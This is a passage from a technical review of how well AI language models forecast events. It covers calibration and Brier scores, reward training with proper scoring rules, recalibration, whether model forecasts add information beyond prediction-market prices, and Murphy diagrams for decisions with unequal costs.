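Only Claude's Brier score looks dependable. The last three columns are more reliable for all five models because they count both 10% and 90% as 90% confidence, which is correct however a model interpreted the instruction. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 the gap was 15 points, far less than the expected calibration error of 40 points that Nel reported. The corrected gaps are compatible with Nel's suggestion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but they can't establish it, because the five models come from five developers and differ in too many other ways.

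Claude's Murphy terms, calculated from Nel's bins, are 0.020 for miscalibration, 0.034 for resolution and 0.241 for uncertainty. With 300 questions in ten bins, chance alone would add about 0.007 to the miscalibration and 0.006 to the resolution. The overconfidence is clearest at the extremes. Claude gave 20 events an average probability of 95%, and 14 happened. It gave 36 events an average of 5%, and seven happened. It was therefore wrong on 13 of these 56 events, when its probabilities implied about three.

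Li and colleagues found the same resolution, 0.034, and a miscalibration of 0.012 for a Claude Opus model, also without search, on Polymarket questions. The models in the January study had web research and resolutions of 0.054 to 0.085. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions differed, but missing information seems to have worsened the scores of the models without search more than overconfidence did.

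### Newer models

Evidence on the models of late 2026 is mixed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested eight models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores (0.173 and 0.181), but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. On that many questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts filled ten bins evenly would get an error of about 0.06 by chance. Astra's error is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, while Opus's is too large to be chance if the questions are independent. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of the errors, so it doesn't show whether Opus was overconfident or underconfident.

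The same benchmark included two models that their developers had trained to return calibrated probabilities. Both models answered without searching and scored about the same as a forecaster who always says 50%.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) offers some evidence against overconfidence. It compared football forecasts with results and found no consistent bias in calibration. But its calibration curves average the probabilities of seven model versions, and an average is usually less extreme than the forecasts that go into it, so the individual models could still have been overconfident.

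Overconfidence was most severe when a model forecast its own success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for the probability that it would settle each of 87 open mathematical conjectures, then had it attempt them.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
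| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve 62% of the conjectures, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 50% every time. The bands imply a miscalibration of about 0.267 and a resolution of only 0.010. The probabilities still carried some information, because in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher probability 71% of the time.

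### One model trained with five rewards

Developers can also train a model on its forecasting scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, in five runs that differed only in which proper score was the reward. The model answered each question eight times, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The rewards were the Brier, log and spherical scores and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

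The researchers then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five answers per question. The last four columns come from the bias–information–noise model and show how much each part improved the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – | – |
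| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 | 9.89 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 | 8.13 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 | 5.84 |

All five versions were significantly better than the untrained model. The log and Brier rewards gave almost the same total gain, but from different mixtures of noise reduction and information. Reducing bias accounted for the largest part of the gain under every reward. The trained models used low probabilities more often than the untrained one, which fits the lean towards "yes" that Bosse and colleagues found. Simple recalibration could probably have achieved much of that bias reduction without any training.

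The table is based on one training run per reward, so the researchers repeated the log and Brier versions three times each. The log reward now had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two were exactly equal at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Calibration error was lower on average with the log reward (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst log run was no better than the best Brier run. The mix of information, noise and bias still differed, with the Brier-trained models gaining 2.5% from information but losing 2.3% to noise and 1.2% to bias relative to the log-trained ones.

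A developer can therefore choose the reward according to how people will use the forecasts. If people will act on single forecasts, the log reward looks preferable, because its models were less noisy and probably better calibrated. If the developer combines several answers, some of the noise cancels and extra information matters more. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained one from 0.165 to 0.163, though this comparison comes from a single training run of each. Beta(8,8) seems a poor choice where extreme confidence is dangerous, since it hardly penalises errors far from 50% and left most of the calibration error in place. All of these results come from one model and one set of questions.

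A training algorithm can also remove a proper score's incentive to report honest probabilities. GRPO, a popular training method, divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pushes the model to report a probability proportional to q/σ instead of q, where q is the probability of an outcome given the evidence and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when that outcome occurs.

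Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the answers vary slightly around 70%. On the Brier score, the spread of rewards is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and to 0.7 if it does not. The target becomes

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 84%

When the answers reach 84%, the same calculation gives about 93%, and the target keeps rising towards 100%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the proper scores but left accuracy largely unchanged. The five-reward experiment left out the division, which avoided the problem.

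### Where good average calibration hides overconfidence

Calibration errors in different topics can cancel out. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 political events and 100 sports events, and 90 of the political events and 70 of the sports events happen. Overall, 160 of the 200 events happen, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is ten points underconfident about politics and ten points overconfident about sports. A reliability curve for each topic would show both errors.

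Such curves need far more questions than most studies have. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on six topics, with 25 questions per topic. GPT-5's expected calibration error ranged from 0.09 in geopolitics to 0.26 in sports. But with 25 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.14 if its forecasts fell into five bins and 0.2 if they fell into ten, so these figures are not good evidence that GPT-5's calibration varied by topic.

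Some of the other results seem to contain the same confusion as Nel's. On geopolitics, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40. If the model had stated the probability of "yes", its score could not have exceeded 0.34, because a forecast on the same side of 50% as the model's answer scores at most 0.25 when the answer is right and at most 1 when it is wrong.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, with over 1,000 shared ForecastBench questions in each comparison. The best forecasters' calibration error was generally higher in finance than in politics. Their Brier scores were also far worse in finance (0.210 to 0.247) than in politics (0.075 to 0.111). The finance scores were close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get.

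Overconfidence in extreme forecasts can have little effect on average miscalibration because few forecasts are that extreme. If a model gives a 99% probability to 50 events out of 1,000 and 45 of those 50 happen, it fails ten times as often as it should, yet this adds only 0.0004 to its miscalibration. Comparing the number of failures among forecasts above 95% or below 5% with the number those forecasts imply can reveal the problem, but it takes a lot of data. A model that gives 99% fifty times without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 6%. About 300 such forecasts without a failure are needed to support a rate below 1%.

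A model's miscalibration may show up only when the type of question changes. Models that say 40% on average look too high when 29% of events happen, but they would look right if 40% did. Rates do vary this much between question sets. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces one set in which 22% of the answers were "yes" and another in which 62% were. Comparing average forecasts with observed frequencies for each source, period and type of question would show whether good calibration carries over.

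Changing what the model reads can matter as much. Karkar and Chopra describe a model that was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines about possible increases, it predicted with 65% confidence that they would, and was wrong. A calibration test that gave the model no news would not measure this behaviour.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

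If a forecaster is overconfident in a stable way, its past record shows how much to correct its forecasts. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every forecast by a constant learned from past questions. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 99% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. Nel recommends such a correction before anyone relies on a model's confidence, but did not test one.

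*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that recalibrating forecasts by rescaling them can't improve their resolution, or ability to tell events apart, because it leaves their order unchanged. In an extreme case, perfect recalibration would improve the conjecture-solving model's Brier score from about 0.35 to 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 from always forecasting the true success rate. In the January study, even a perfectly recalibrated Gemini 2.5 Flash would have scored 0.153, worse than the 0.149 GPT-5 scored without recalibration.

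To improve its resolution, a model needs more evidence or must use its evidence better. Search improved the Brier scores of all eight models in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Combining models can also help. Peng and colleagues took pairs of models that were each weaker than the best model in their group, learned weights for them on half the questions and tested the combination on the other half. The combination matched or beat the group's best model for 28% of the 1,121 pairs, and recalibrating the models separately did not generally explain the gains.

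Sarfati and colleagues studied the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model that remained overconfident even though its developer had trained it specifically to forecast. A small classifier used these activations to estimate whether the model's answer was right, and its estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Some of the overconfidence therefore arises in how the model reports its uncertainty. Unlike rescaling, such a classifier can also change how the forecasts rank, but it too has to be trained on past outcomes.

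Recalibration fails when past questions are too few or too different from the new ones. If 17 of 20 events forecast at 95% happened, the natural correction is to lower 95% to 85%, but the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. In the politics and sports example, recalibrating on both topics together changes nothing, because the combined forecasts are already perfectly calibrated. Applying the sports correction to politics would lower the forecast from 80% to 70% when 90% of the events happen. The gap would double from 10 to 20 points, which would quadruple the miscalibration because the gap is squared.

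Real forecasts can be overconfident or underconfident, and by different amounts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were often too close to 50%, so a general correction for overconfidence would make them worse. The correction needed also varied with the time left before the outcome. For AI systems, a new model, prompt or search tool can make an old correction obsolete. Search lowered the calibration error of seven of the eight models in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* but raised that of Qwen3.6-35B from 0.125 to 0.139. A developer should therefore fit the correction on older questions, test it on newer ones and repeat the test after every upgrade.

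### When people or machines act on the probability

The harm from overconfidence depends on how people use the forecasts. A mathematician who only wants to choose which conjectures to try first can still use an overconfident model's ranking. The model solved three of the nine conjectures to which it gave at least an 80% chance, and six of the other 78. A manager who budgets by the stated probabilities would expect seven or eight successes from those nine.

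Overconfidence is riskier when a probability threshold triggers action automatically. Suppose an AI agent may change a computer system without human review whenever it gives at least a 95% chance that the change is safe. If the agent is overconfident, more than 5% of those changes may fail, and no reviewer will have had a chance to catch them. An underconfident agent would send too many changes to reviewers, which wastes time but keeps the safeguard working.

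Among changes that carry the same real risk, the threshold also lets through those whose safety the agent overestimated. A calibration test for such a system should therefore use the changes that pass the threshold, since the agent can be well calibrated over all changes but poorly calibrated over these.

A stricter confidence threshold may not reduce errors. In Nel's data, Claude's error rate fell from 27% when it was more than 70% confident to 21% when it was more than 90% confident. Qwen's was 32% at both levels, and Kimi's rose from 26% to 31%. For those two models, a stricter threshold would have sent more cases to human reviewers without lowering the error rate among the rest.

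## Whether a forecaster adds information beyond a market price

Prediction markets already publish good probabilities for many questions. A model that repeats the market price scores as well as the market, even if it has no other information about the subject. Someone who can see the price gains nothing from that model, however high it ranks, and may learn more from a less accurate model that adds information the price doesn't reflect.

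Suppose events depend on two unrelated clues. Traders know the first, so the price is either 70% or 30%. A model has only the second, which is weaker, so it forecasts either 60% or 40%. The four combinations of price and forecast are equally common.

| Market price | Model's forecast | Share of events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% |

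The price and the model are both calibrated. The price has a Brier score of 0.21 and the model 0.24, but combining them gives the percentages in the last column, which score 0.20. A second model that copies the price also scores 0.21, so it ranks above the first, even though only the first adds information beyond the price.

### Skill scores leave the order unchanged

A market price can serve as a reference forecast, a freely available yardstick for other forecasts. The Brier skill score expresses the comparison as a percentage:

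Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A skill score of zero means the forecaster only matches the reference. In the example, the independent model has a skill of 4% relative to a constant forecast of 50% but −14% relative to the price. The copier has a skill of 16% relative to the constant forecast and 0% relative to the price. A skill score therefore means little unless the publisher names the reference.

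Scoring everyone against the price looks like a way to catch copiers, but it can't change their rank. On a shared set of questions,

Average lead over the price = price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

The price's Brier score is the same for every forecaster scored on the same questions, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. If A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.01, A's lead over the price is also 0.01 larger than B's. The skill score divides by the price's Brier score, which keeps the same ranking. Subtracting the price's score can reorder forecasters who answered different questions, as ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment does, but only by correcting for the mix of questions.

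*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best of these was a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 combinations included the price.

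### Testing for added information

An encompassing test asks whether a forecast still helps to predict the outcome once the price is known. The analyst fits a logistic regression to resolved questions:

Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast

If c is zero, the price "encompasses" the forecast, meaning the forecast adds no information beyond the price. In the example, b is about 1.06 and c is about 1.21, so the weaker model adds information.

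Economists have long used such tests. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026), which applies one to recession forecasts, cites early work by Fair and Shiller (1990) and an extension to probabilities by Clements and Harvey (2010). *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) tests whether the two forecasts should get weights of exactly one and zero. That is too strict here, since a miscalibrated price could fail the test because b differs from one, even if the model adds nothing.

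A second measure is the gain in log-likelihood. The analyst fits the regression with and without the forecast and compares the average log scores of the two fits. The unit is the nat, which is one point of log score when the logarithm is natural. In the example, the log score improves from 0.611 to 0.587, a gain of 0.024 nats per question. The copier's gain is zero. A gain of 0.001 nats is like raising the probability of what actually happened from 50% to 50.05%, and a gain of 0.09 nats is like raising it to 54.7%.

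Collinearity, the overlap between two predictors, affects the log-likelihood gain less than it affects the coefficient c. If a model copies the price exactly, the regression fits equally well with all the weight on the price, all on the model, or half on each. The data therefore cannot determine c, but the gain is zero however the weight is split. If the model nearly copies the price, c can be estimated, but less precisely. When the two sets of log-odds have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of c is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

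Small samples inflate the gain, because an extra predictor always lets a regression fit some of the noise. If a forecast adds no information beyond the price, the expected gain is still about 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions, or 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.010 with 50. The analyst can subtract this amount, or fit the regression on half the questions and measure the gain on the other half.

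Neither c nor the gain is precise enough to rank individual models. When Vaticinus split each round's questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for c and 0.09 for the gain. Detecting a true gain of 0.001 nats with 80% power would take about 3,900 independent questions.

### Why a weaker forecaster can help

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when a model improves an existing forecast under the Brier score. Let g be the price, f the model's forecast and o the outcome. A combination moves the price part of the way towards the model:

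Combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

Let M be the average of (f − g)(g − o), and A the average of (f − g)². Then

Best λ = −M/A

Improvement in Brier score = M²/A

What matters is whether the model tends to disagree with the price in the direction that corrects the price's errors. If it does, M is negative and the model deserves a positive weight. In the example, M is −0.01 and A is 0.05, so the best λ is 0.2 and the Brier score improves by 0.002. (The regression achieves the full improvement of 0.010 because its weights don't have to add up to one.)

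A model can therefore score worse than the market price on every leaderboard and still be useful. *TimeSeek* (2026) reported results consistent with this. The sizes of the models' errors had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the sizes of the market's errors, and the models were most competitive when the price was near 50%. But different errors alone don't make a model useful, since a model that adds random noise to the price also makes different errors.

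### ForecastBench entries against the price

In an August 2026 forum analysis, Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. After a false discovery correction, 442 scored significantly worse than the price and none scored significantly better.

Two entries did pass uncorrected tests. Cassi led the price by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters led it by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had already named them, Cassi in the Forecasting Research Institute's July post and the superforecasters in Good Judgment's reply.

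The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on market questions. Many of those questions are also in Dominus's test, so the winner's curse still applies. Dominus also resampled questions individually, which makes the intervals too narrow if the questions are related.

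The 442 entries lost to the market price on the day forecasts were due. The prompts contained an older, less accurate price, which some of the entries may have matched or beaten, although Dominus writes that they lost to the price they were "handed".

Dominus's "copier line" is the Brier Index that an entry would earn by submitting a market price unchanged. Submitting the due-date price gives an adjusted score of zero, which corresponded to an index of 72.3 in August 2026. Submitting the older price given in the prompts would have earned 70.9. At that time, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored 70.9 or lower on market questions. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above 70.9, and Cassi scored 5.7 points above it.

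ForecastBench's baseline models show how much of a score can come from the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price in the prompt, barely better than always answering 50%. It rose to 68.1 with the price, but copying the price would have scored 70.9.

High-scoring forecasts can also be very close to the market price. One leading entry was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts. This doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster may reach the same number independently, and outside teams do not publish their prompts. An entry that scores worse than the market price may still add information, as the example with two clues shows.

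### How much information the models add

Vaticinus measured added information directly, using 370,972 resolved forecasts from ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. It builds forecasting systems, so it has a stake in how people judge rival models. Its preprint reports that frontier models produced an average log-likelihood gain of 0.0046 nats before the small-sample correction and 0.0012 after it. The correction matters most for recent rounds, where fewer questions have resolved. After correction, the gain did not rise between 2024 and 2026.

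For superforecasters, the corrected gain was 0.091 nats, about 75 times as large. It comes from a single round in July 2024, with 23 people and 56 market questions. On the same questions, the superforecasters gained 0.084 nats and the models lost 0.003. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the human advantage could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate.

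Some of the human gain may also come from newer information. The price that Vaticinus used has a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. If Vaticinus used an older price, superforecasters would get credit for news that the market price also reflected by the time the forecasts were due. Part of the gain may also come from correcting known biases in market prices, which requires no private information about the event.

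The estimate for models is more reliable because it covers 25 rounds, and a check on held-out questions from the first round also gave a value close to zero. But it applies to models that ForecastBench ran with standard prompts. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.0040 nats, but that average falls to about zero without their best round. The preprint therefore gives little evidence on whether the best research systems of late 2026 add information.

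### Evidence from other studies

Tiwari and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, found that adding AI models' forecasts to existing ones improved accuracy overall. They asked four open-weight models 4,974 resolved questions without letting them search or see the existing forecasts, which came from markets, human crowds and statistical models. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, against 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. Combining the models with those forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

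The gain depended heavily on the source of the existing forecast:

| Source | Questions | Existing forecast | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| INFER (human crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |

The Polymarket gain is indistinguishable from zero, which agrees with the preprint. Across markets and crowds, the combined weight on the models fell from 0.20 where participation was lowest to 0.03 where it was highest. A plausible reason is that the price in a busy market already reflects most of the information in a model's forecast, but participation was not assigned at random, so other differences could explain the drop.

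The forecasts were retrospective, so leaked outcomes could have contributed to the gain. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the improvement was similar in size (0.0023), but its interval included zero.

*AIA Forecaster* reports that combining its system's forecasts with the market price improved on the price alone, even in heavily traded markets. On 1,610 questions, the system scored worse than the price (0.126 against 0.111, where lower is better), but a combination with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. But Bridgewater, the investment firm that built the system, also wrote the report. The test was also a backtest, so leaked outcomes may have contributed to the gain here too.

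In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided this problem by saving search results while the questions were still open. Four models then read the saved pages without seeing the price. On 144 questions from September 2026, just before the event, the models' average forecast scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176. A blend with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179. Applying Tiwari and colleagues' formula to the published scores makes M positive, so any positive weight on the models would have made the forecast worse than the price alone. Over all the forecast dates, the best weight on the models was about 2%, with almost no improvement over the price. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain, but this is the cleanest test of models that read current evidence, and it supports the near-zero finding.

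The models in *ForecastGym* were about as well calibrated as the market but had half its resolution. Much of the shortfall arose because their searches missed public facts. Better research might therefore add information that better calibration would not.

Models may also add more information in specialised markets. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on whether company executives would use particular words in calls with investors. Combining the price with a model's forecast improved predictions for these contracts, but the result may not extend to other kinds.

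Betting returns offer another check, because a forecaster with information missing from the market price should be able to profit from it. Yang and colleagues gave models the Kalshi prices and found that GPT-5's Brier score was slightly better than the market's (0.184 against 0.187). But a simple strategy that bet one dollar on each of GPT-5's forecasts returned only 94 cents on average, and no model broke even. In *ForecastGym*, betting where the models' forecasts differed from market prices did not make a significant profit either. Trading costs can exceed the gains from a small advantage, so a loss does not prove that a forecast contains no new information.

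Whether to show a model the price depends on how people will use its forecast. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' comparisons, showing the model the existing forecast cut the amount it improved a combined forecast's Brier score by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard should include the price in the prompt. If a user plans to combine the model with the market, they should get the model's forecast without showing it the price, then combine the two.

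## When errors have unequal costs or the event is rare

An unnecessary flood warning usually does far less harm than a flood without a warning, so someone who decides when to issue warnings wants a forecaster that rarely misses a flood, even if it gives some false alarms. That forecaster may not be the one with the best Brier score.

### The loss at one threshold

Suppose a user can take a precaution before an event. Taking it when nothing happens is a false alarm, and not taking it before the event is a miss. Let a false alarm cost θ and a miss cost 1 − θ. If the probability of the event is p, then

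Expected cost of acting = (1 − p)θ

Expected cost of not acting = p(1 − θ)

Acting is cheaper whenever p is above θ, so θ is also the user's threshold for action. The elementary score is the cost to a user with this threshold who follows the forecast f:

- θ if f is above θ and the event does not happen
- 1 − θ if f is at or below θ and the event happens
- 0 otherwise

Real costs rarely add up to 1, but only their ratio affects the threshold. If a needless precaution costs $1,000 and a miss costs $19,000, the threshold is 1,000/(1,000 + 19,000) = 5%. Multiplying the elementary score by $20,000 gives the cost in dollars.

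Models A and B from the decomposition example show how much the threshold matters. A's forecasts of 20% and 40% were calibrated. B had a slightly better Brier score, even though the events it put at 0% happened 10% of the time and those it put at 70% happened 50% of the time.

A user with a 5% threshold who follows A acts on all 1,000 questions, because A's forecasts are always high enough. This produces 700 false alarms and no misses, so the average loss is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If the same user follows B, they act on 500 questions and have 250 false alarms and 50 misses, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.060. In the dollar example, following A costs $700 per question and following B costs $1,200.

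At a threshold of 30%, the loss is 0.30 for a false alarm and 0.70 for a miss. A's average loss is now 0.160 and B's is 0.110, so this user should choose B.

These differences can be much clearer than the difference in Brier scores. If the questions are independent, A's advantage at the 5% threshold is about 3.7 standard errors. B's advantage on the Brier score is at most 0.6 standard errors.

### Murphy diagrams and the weights inside a score

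A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named it after Allan Murphy, who had studied similar plots in the 1970s. For models A and B, some points on the curves are:

| Threshold | Model A's loss | Model B's loss | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.060 | A |
| 10% | 0.070 | 0.070 | equal |
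| 30% | 0.160 | 0.110 | B |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.150 | equal |
| 60% | 0.120 | 0.170 | A |
| 80% | 0.060 | 0.060 | equal |

A is better at action thresholds below 10% and between 50% and 70%. In the higher range, users of B act on its 70% forecasts, but those events happen only half the time. B is better at thresholds between 10% and 50%. From 70% upwards, users of either model never act, so the two are equal.

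Every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted average of elementary scores over the thresholds, apart from technical exceptions that don't matter in practice. The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight, so it equals twice the area under the curve. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold, where A and B are tied. The log score weights each threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a 1% threshold gets about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold.

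Because of these weights, two proper scores can rank the same pair of forecasters differently. B's log score is infinite, but the rankings would still differ if B had forecast 1% instead of 0%. Its Brier score would then be 0.194, better than A's 0.200, and its log score would be 0.625, worse than A's 0.587.

For example, among the solar-flare forecasts, the Korean agency's had the better Brier score and Trinity College Dublin's had the better log score. The Murphy diagram in Dimitriadis and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the Dublin forecasts had lower losses at thresholds up to about 30% and the Korean forecasts did above 50%. A user who takes precautions at a 10% risk of a flare should therefore prefer the Dublin forecasts, despite their worse Brier score.

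Someone who knows the costs should choose the threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise an analyst could pick 5% to favour A or 30% to favour B. Ehm and colleagues agree with the economist Andrew Patton that people who ask for forecasts should also say how they will score them. They recommend the full diagram in other cases, such as when a weather service has many users with different or unknown costs.

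### When one forecaster is better for everyone

A forecaster whose Murphy curve is never above another's is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. Statisticians call this forecast dominance. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) describes it as an advantage robust to the choice of score.

Dominance is easy to check on past forecasts. The curves are straight between neighbouring stated probabilities, so an analyst only has to compare them at each stated probability and just below it.

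Dominance is also uncommon. One forecaster is guaranteed to dominate another if both make perfect use of their information and the first knows everything the second knows and more. Real forecasters are usually miscalibrated to some extent, and each may know something the other doesn't. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls dominance a "rare situation". Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on 21 events, using artificial data modelled on a public forecasting survey, and found a dominant forecaster in only three of the 45 pairs. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each had the lowest loss at other thresholds.

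Miscalibration can prevent dominance, as it does with models A and B. If a developer corrected B's forecasts from 0% and 70% to 10% and 50%, B's loss would equal A's at thresholds up to 10% and from 50% upwards, and would be lower in between, so B would dominate A. Without the correction, a cautious user would be right to avoid B, even though it has better information.

Even when one curve is lower throughout, luck may explain part of the gap. Ehm and colleagues compared professional economists' probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter with those of a simple model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the economists had lower losses at every threshold, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. Those bands apply to one threshold at a time, so an analyst who scans the whole diagram for significant gaps makes many comparisons. *Forecast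 dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) proposes a test of dominance itself that needs few assumptions.

### Brier scores and betting returns in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena ranks its models by both market return and Brier score. For each forecast, a simulated bettor spends one dollar on "yes" contracts if the model's probability is above the market price and on "no" contracts otherwise. The two rankings barely agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.15 across the 23 models Yang and colleagues tested.

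| Model | Place by Brier score | Place by return | Average return on $1 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1 | 6 | $0.94 | ±0.04 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 20 | $0.86 | ±0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 | 1 | $0.98 | ±0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 2 | $0.97 | ±0.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13 | 3 | $0.97 | ±0.12 |

The places in this table leave out the market itself, which Yang and colleagues include in their ranking.

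Some disagreement between Brier scores and betting returns is to be expected, because a bettor only needs to know which side of the price to take. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a true chance of 60% and a market price of 50%. A forecaster who says 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.2625, which is better than the 0.33 expected for a forecaster who says 90%. But the first forecaster buys "no" and gets back an average of 80 cents per dollar bet, while the second buys "yes" and gets back $1.20.

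The return is closely related to the elementary score with the market price q as the threshold. Ignoring trading costs, a dollar buys 1/q "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − q) "no" contracts, each of which pays $1 if it wins. A wrong "yes" bet therefore forgoes a payout of $1/(1 − q), and a wrong "no" bet forgoes $1/q. These amounts are the elementary score's penalties, q and 1 − q, divided by q(1 − q). This division gives long shots the same extra weight as the log score does, but each question counts at only one threshold.

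This makes the returns very noisy. One correct "yes" bet at a price of 2% pays $50, enough to offset dozens of losing bets. The five models with the highest returns are all among the seven with the widest margins of error, as we would expect if their returns came from a few lucky long shots. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the models good at betting differ from those good at forecasting. At this sample size, the return ranking is a poor measure of either skill.

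Yang and colleagues also divide each model's average profit by its volatility, which gives the Sharpe ratio. This doesn't solve the problem, because every model lost money on average, and dividing a loss by a larger volatility brings it closer to zero. If two models have the same average loss, the one with more erratic results gets the better ratio.

### When the event almost never happens

Suppose the true risk is 1% on each of 250 independent questions. One forecaster always says 1% and a bolder one always says 0.1%. The bolder forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.000099 on each question where the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.0179 on each question where it does. It takes about 181 questions without an event to make up for one event, so the bolder forecaster finishes ahead if there is at most one event in the 250 questions, which happens about 29% of the time.

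On the log score, the bolder forecaster gains 0.009 on each quiet question and loses 2.3 on each event, which wipes out its gains from about 254 quiet questions. It now finishes ahead only if no event happens, which is the case about 8% of the time. The log score also needs fewer questions to detect the cautious forecaster's advantage with 80% power: about 2,100, compared with 3,800 for the Brier score, according to the paired-test formula. The formula is only approximate here because the score differences are so skewed.

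A forecaster who rules out an event that sometimes happens can even get a better Brier score than one who overestimates its risk. A wrong probability raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from the true one, so a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true risk, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out. *The problem with the Brier score* gives an example in which the true risk is 10% and a forecast of 0% scores better on average than one of 25%. It concludes that the Brier score cannot be trusted to identify the better of two forecasts.

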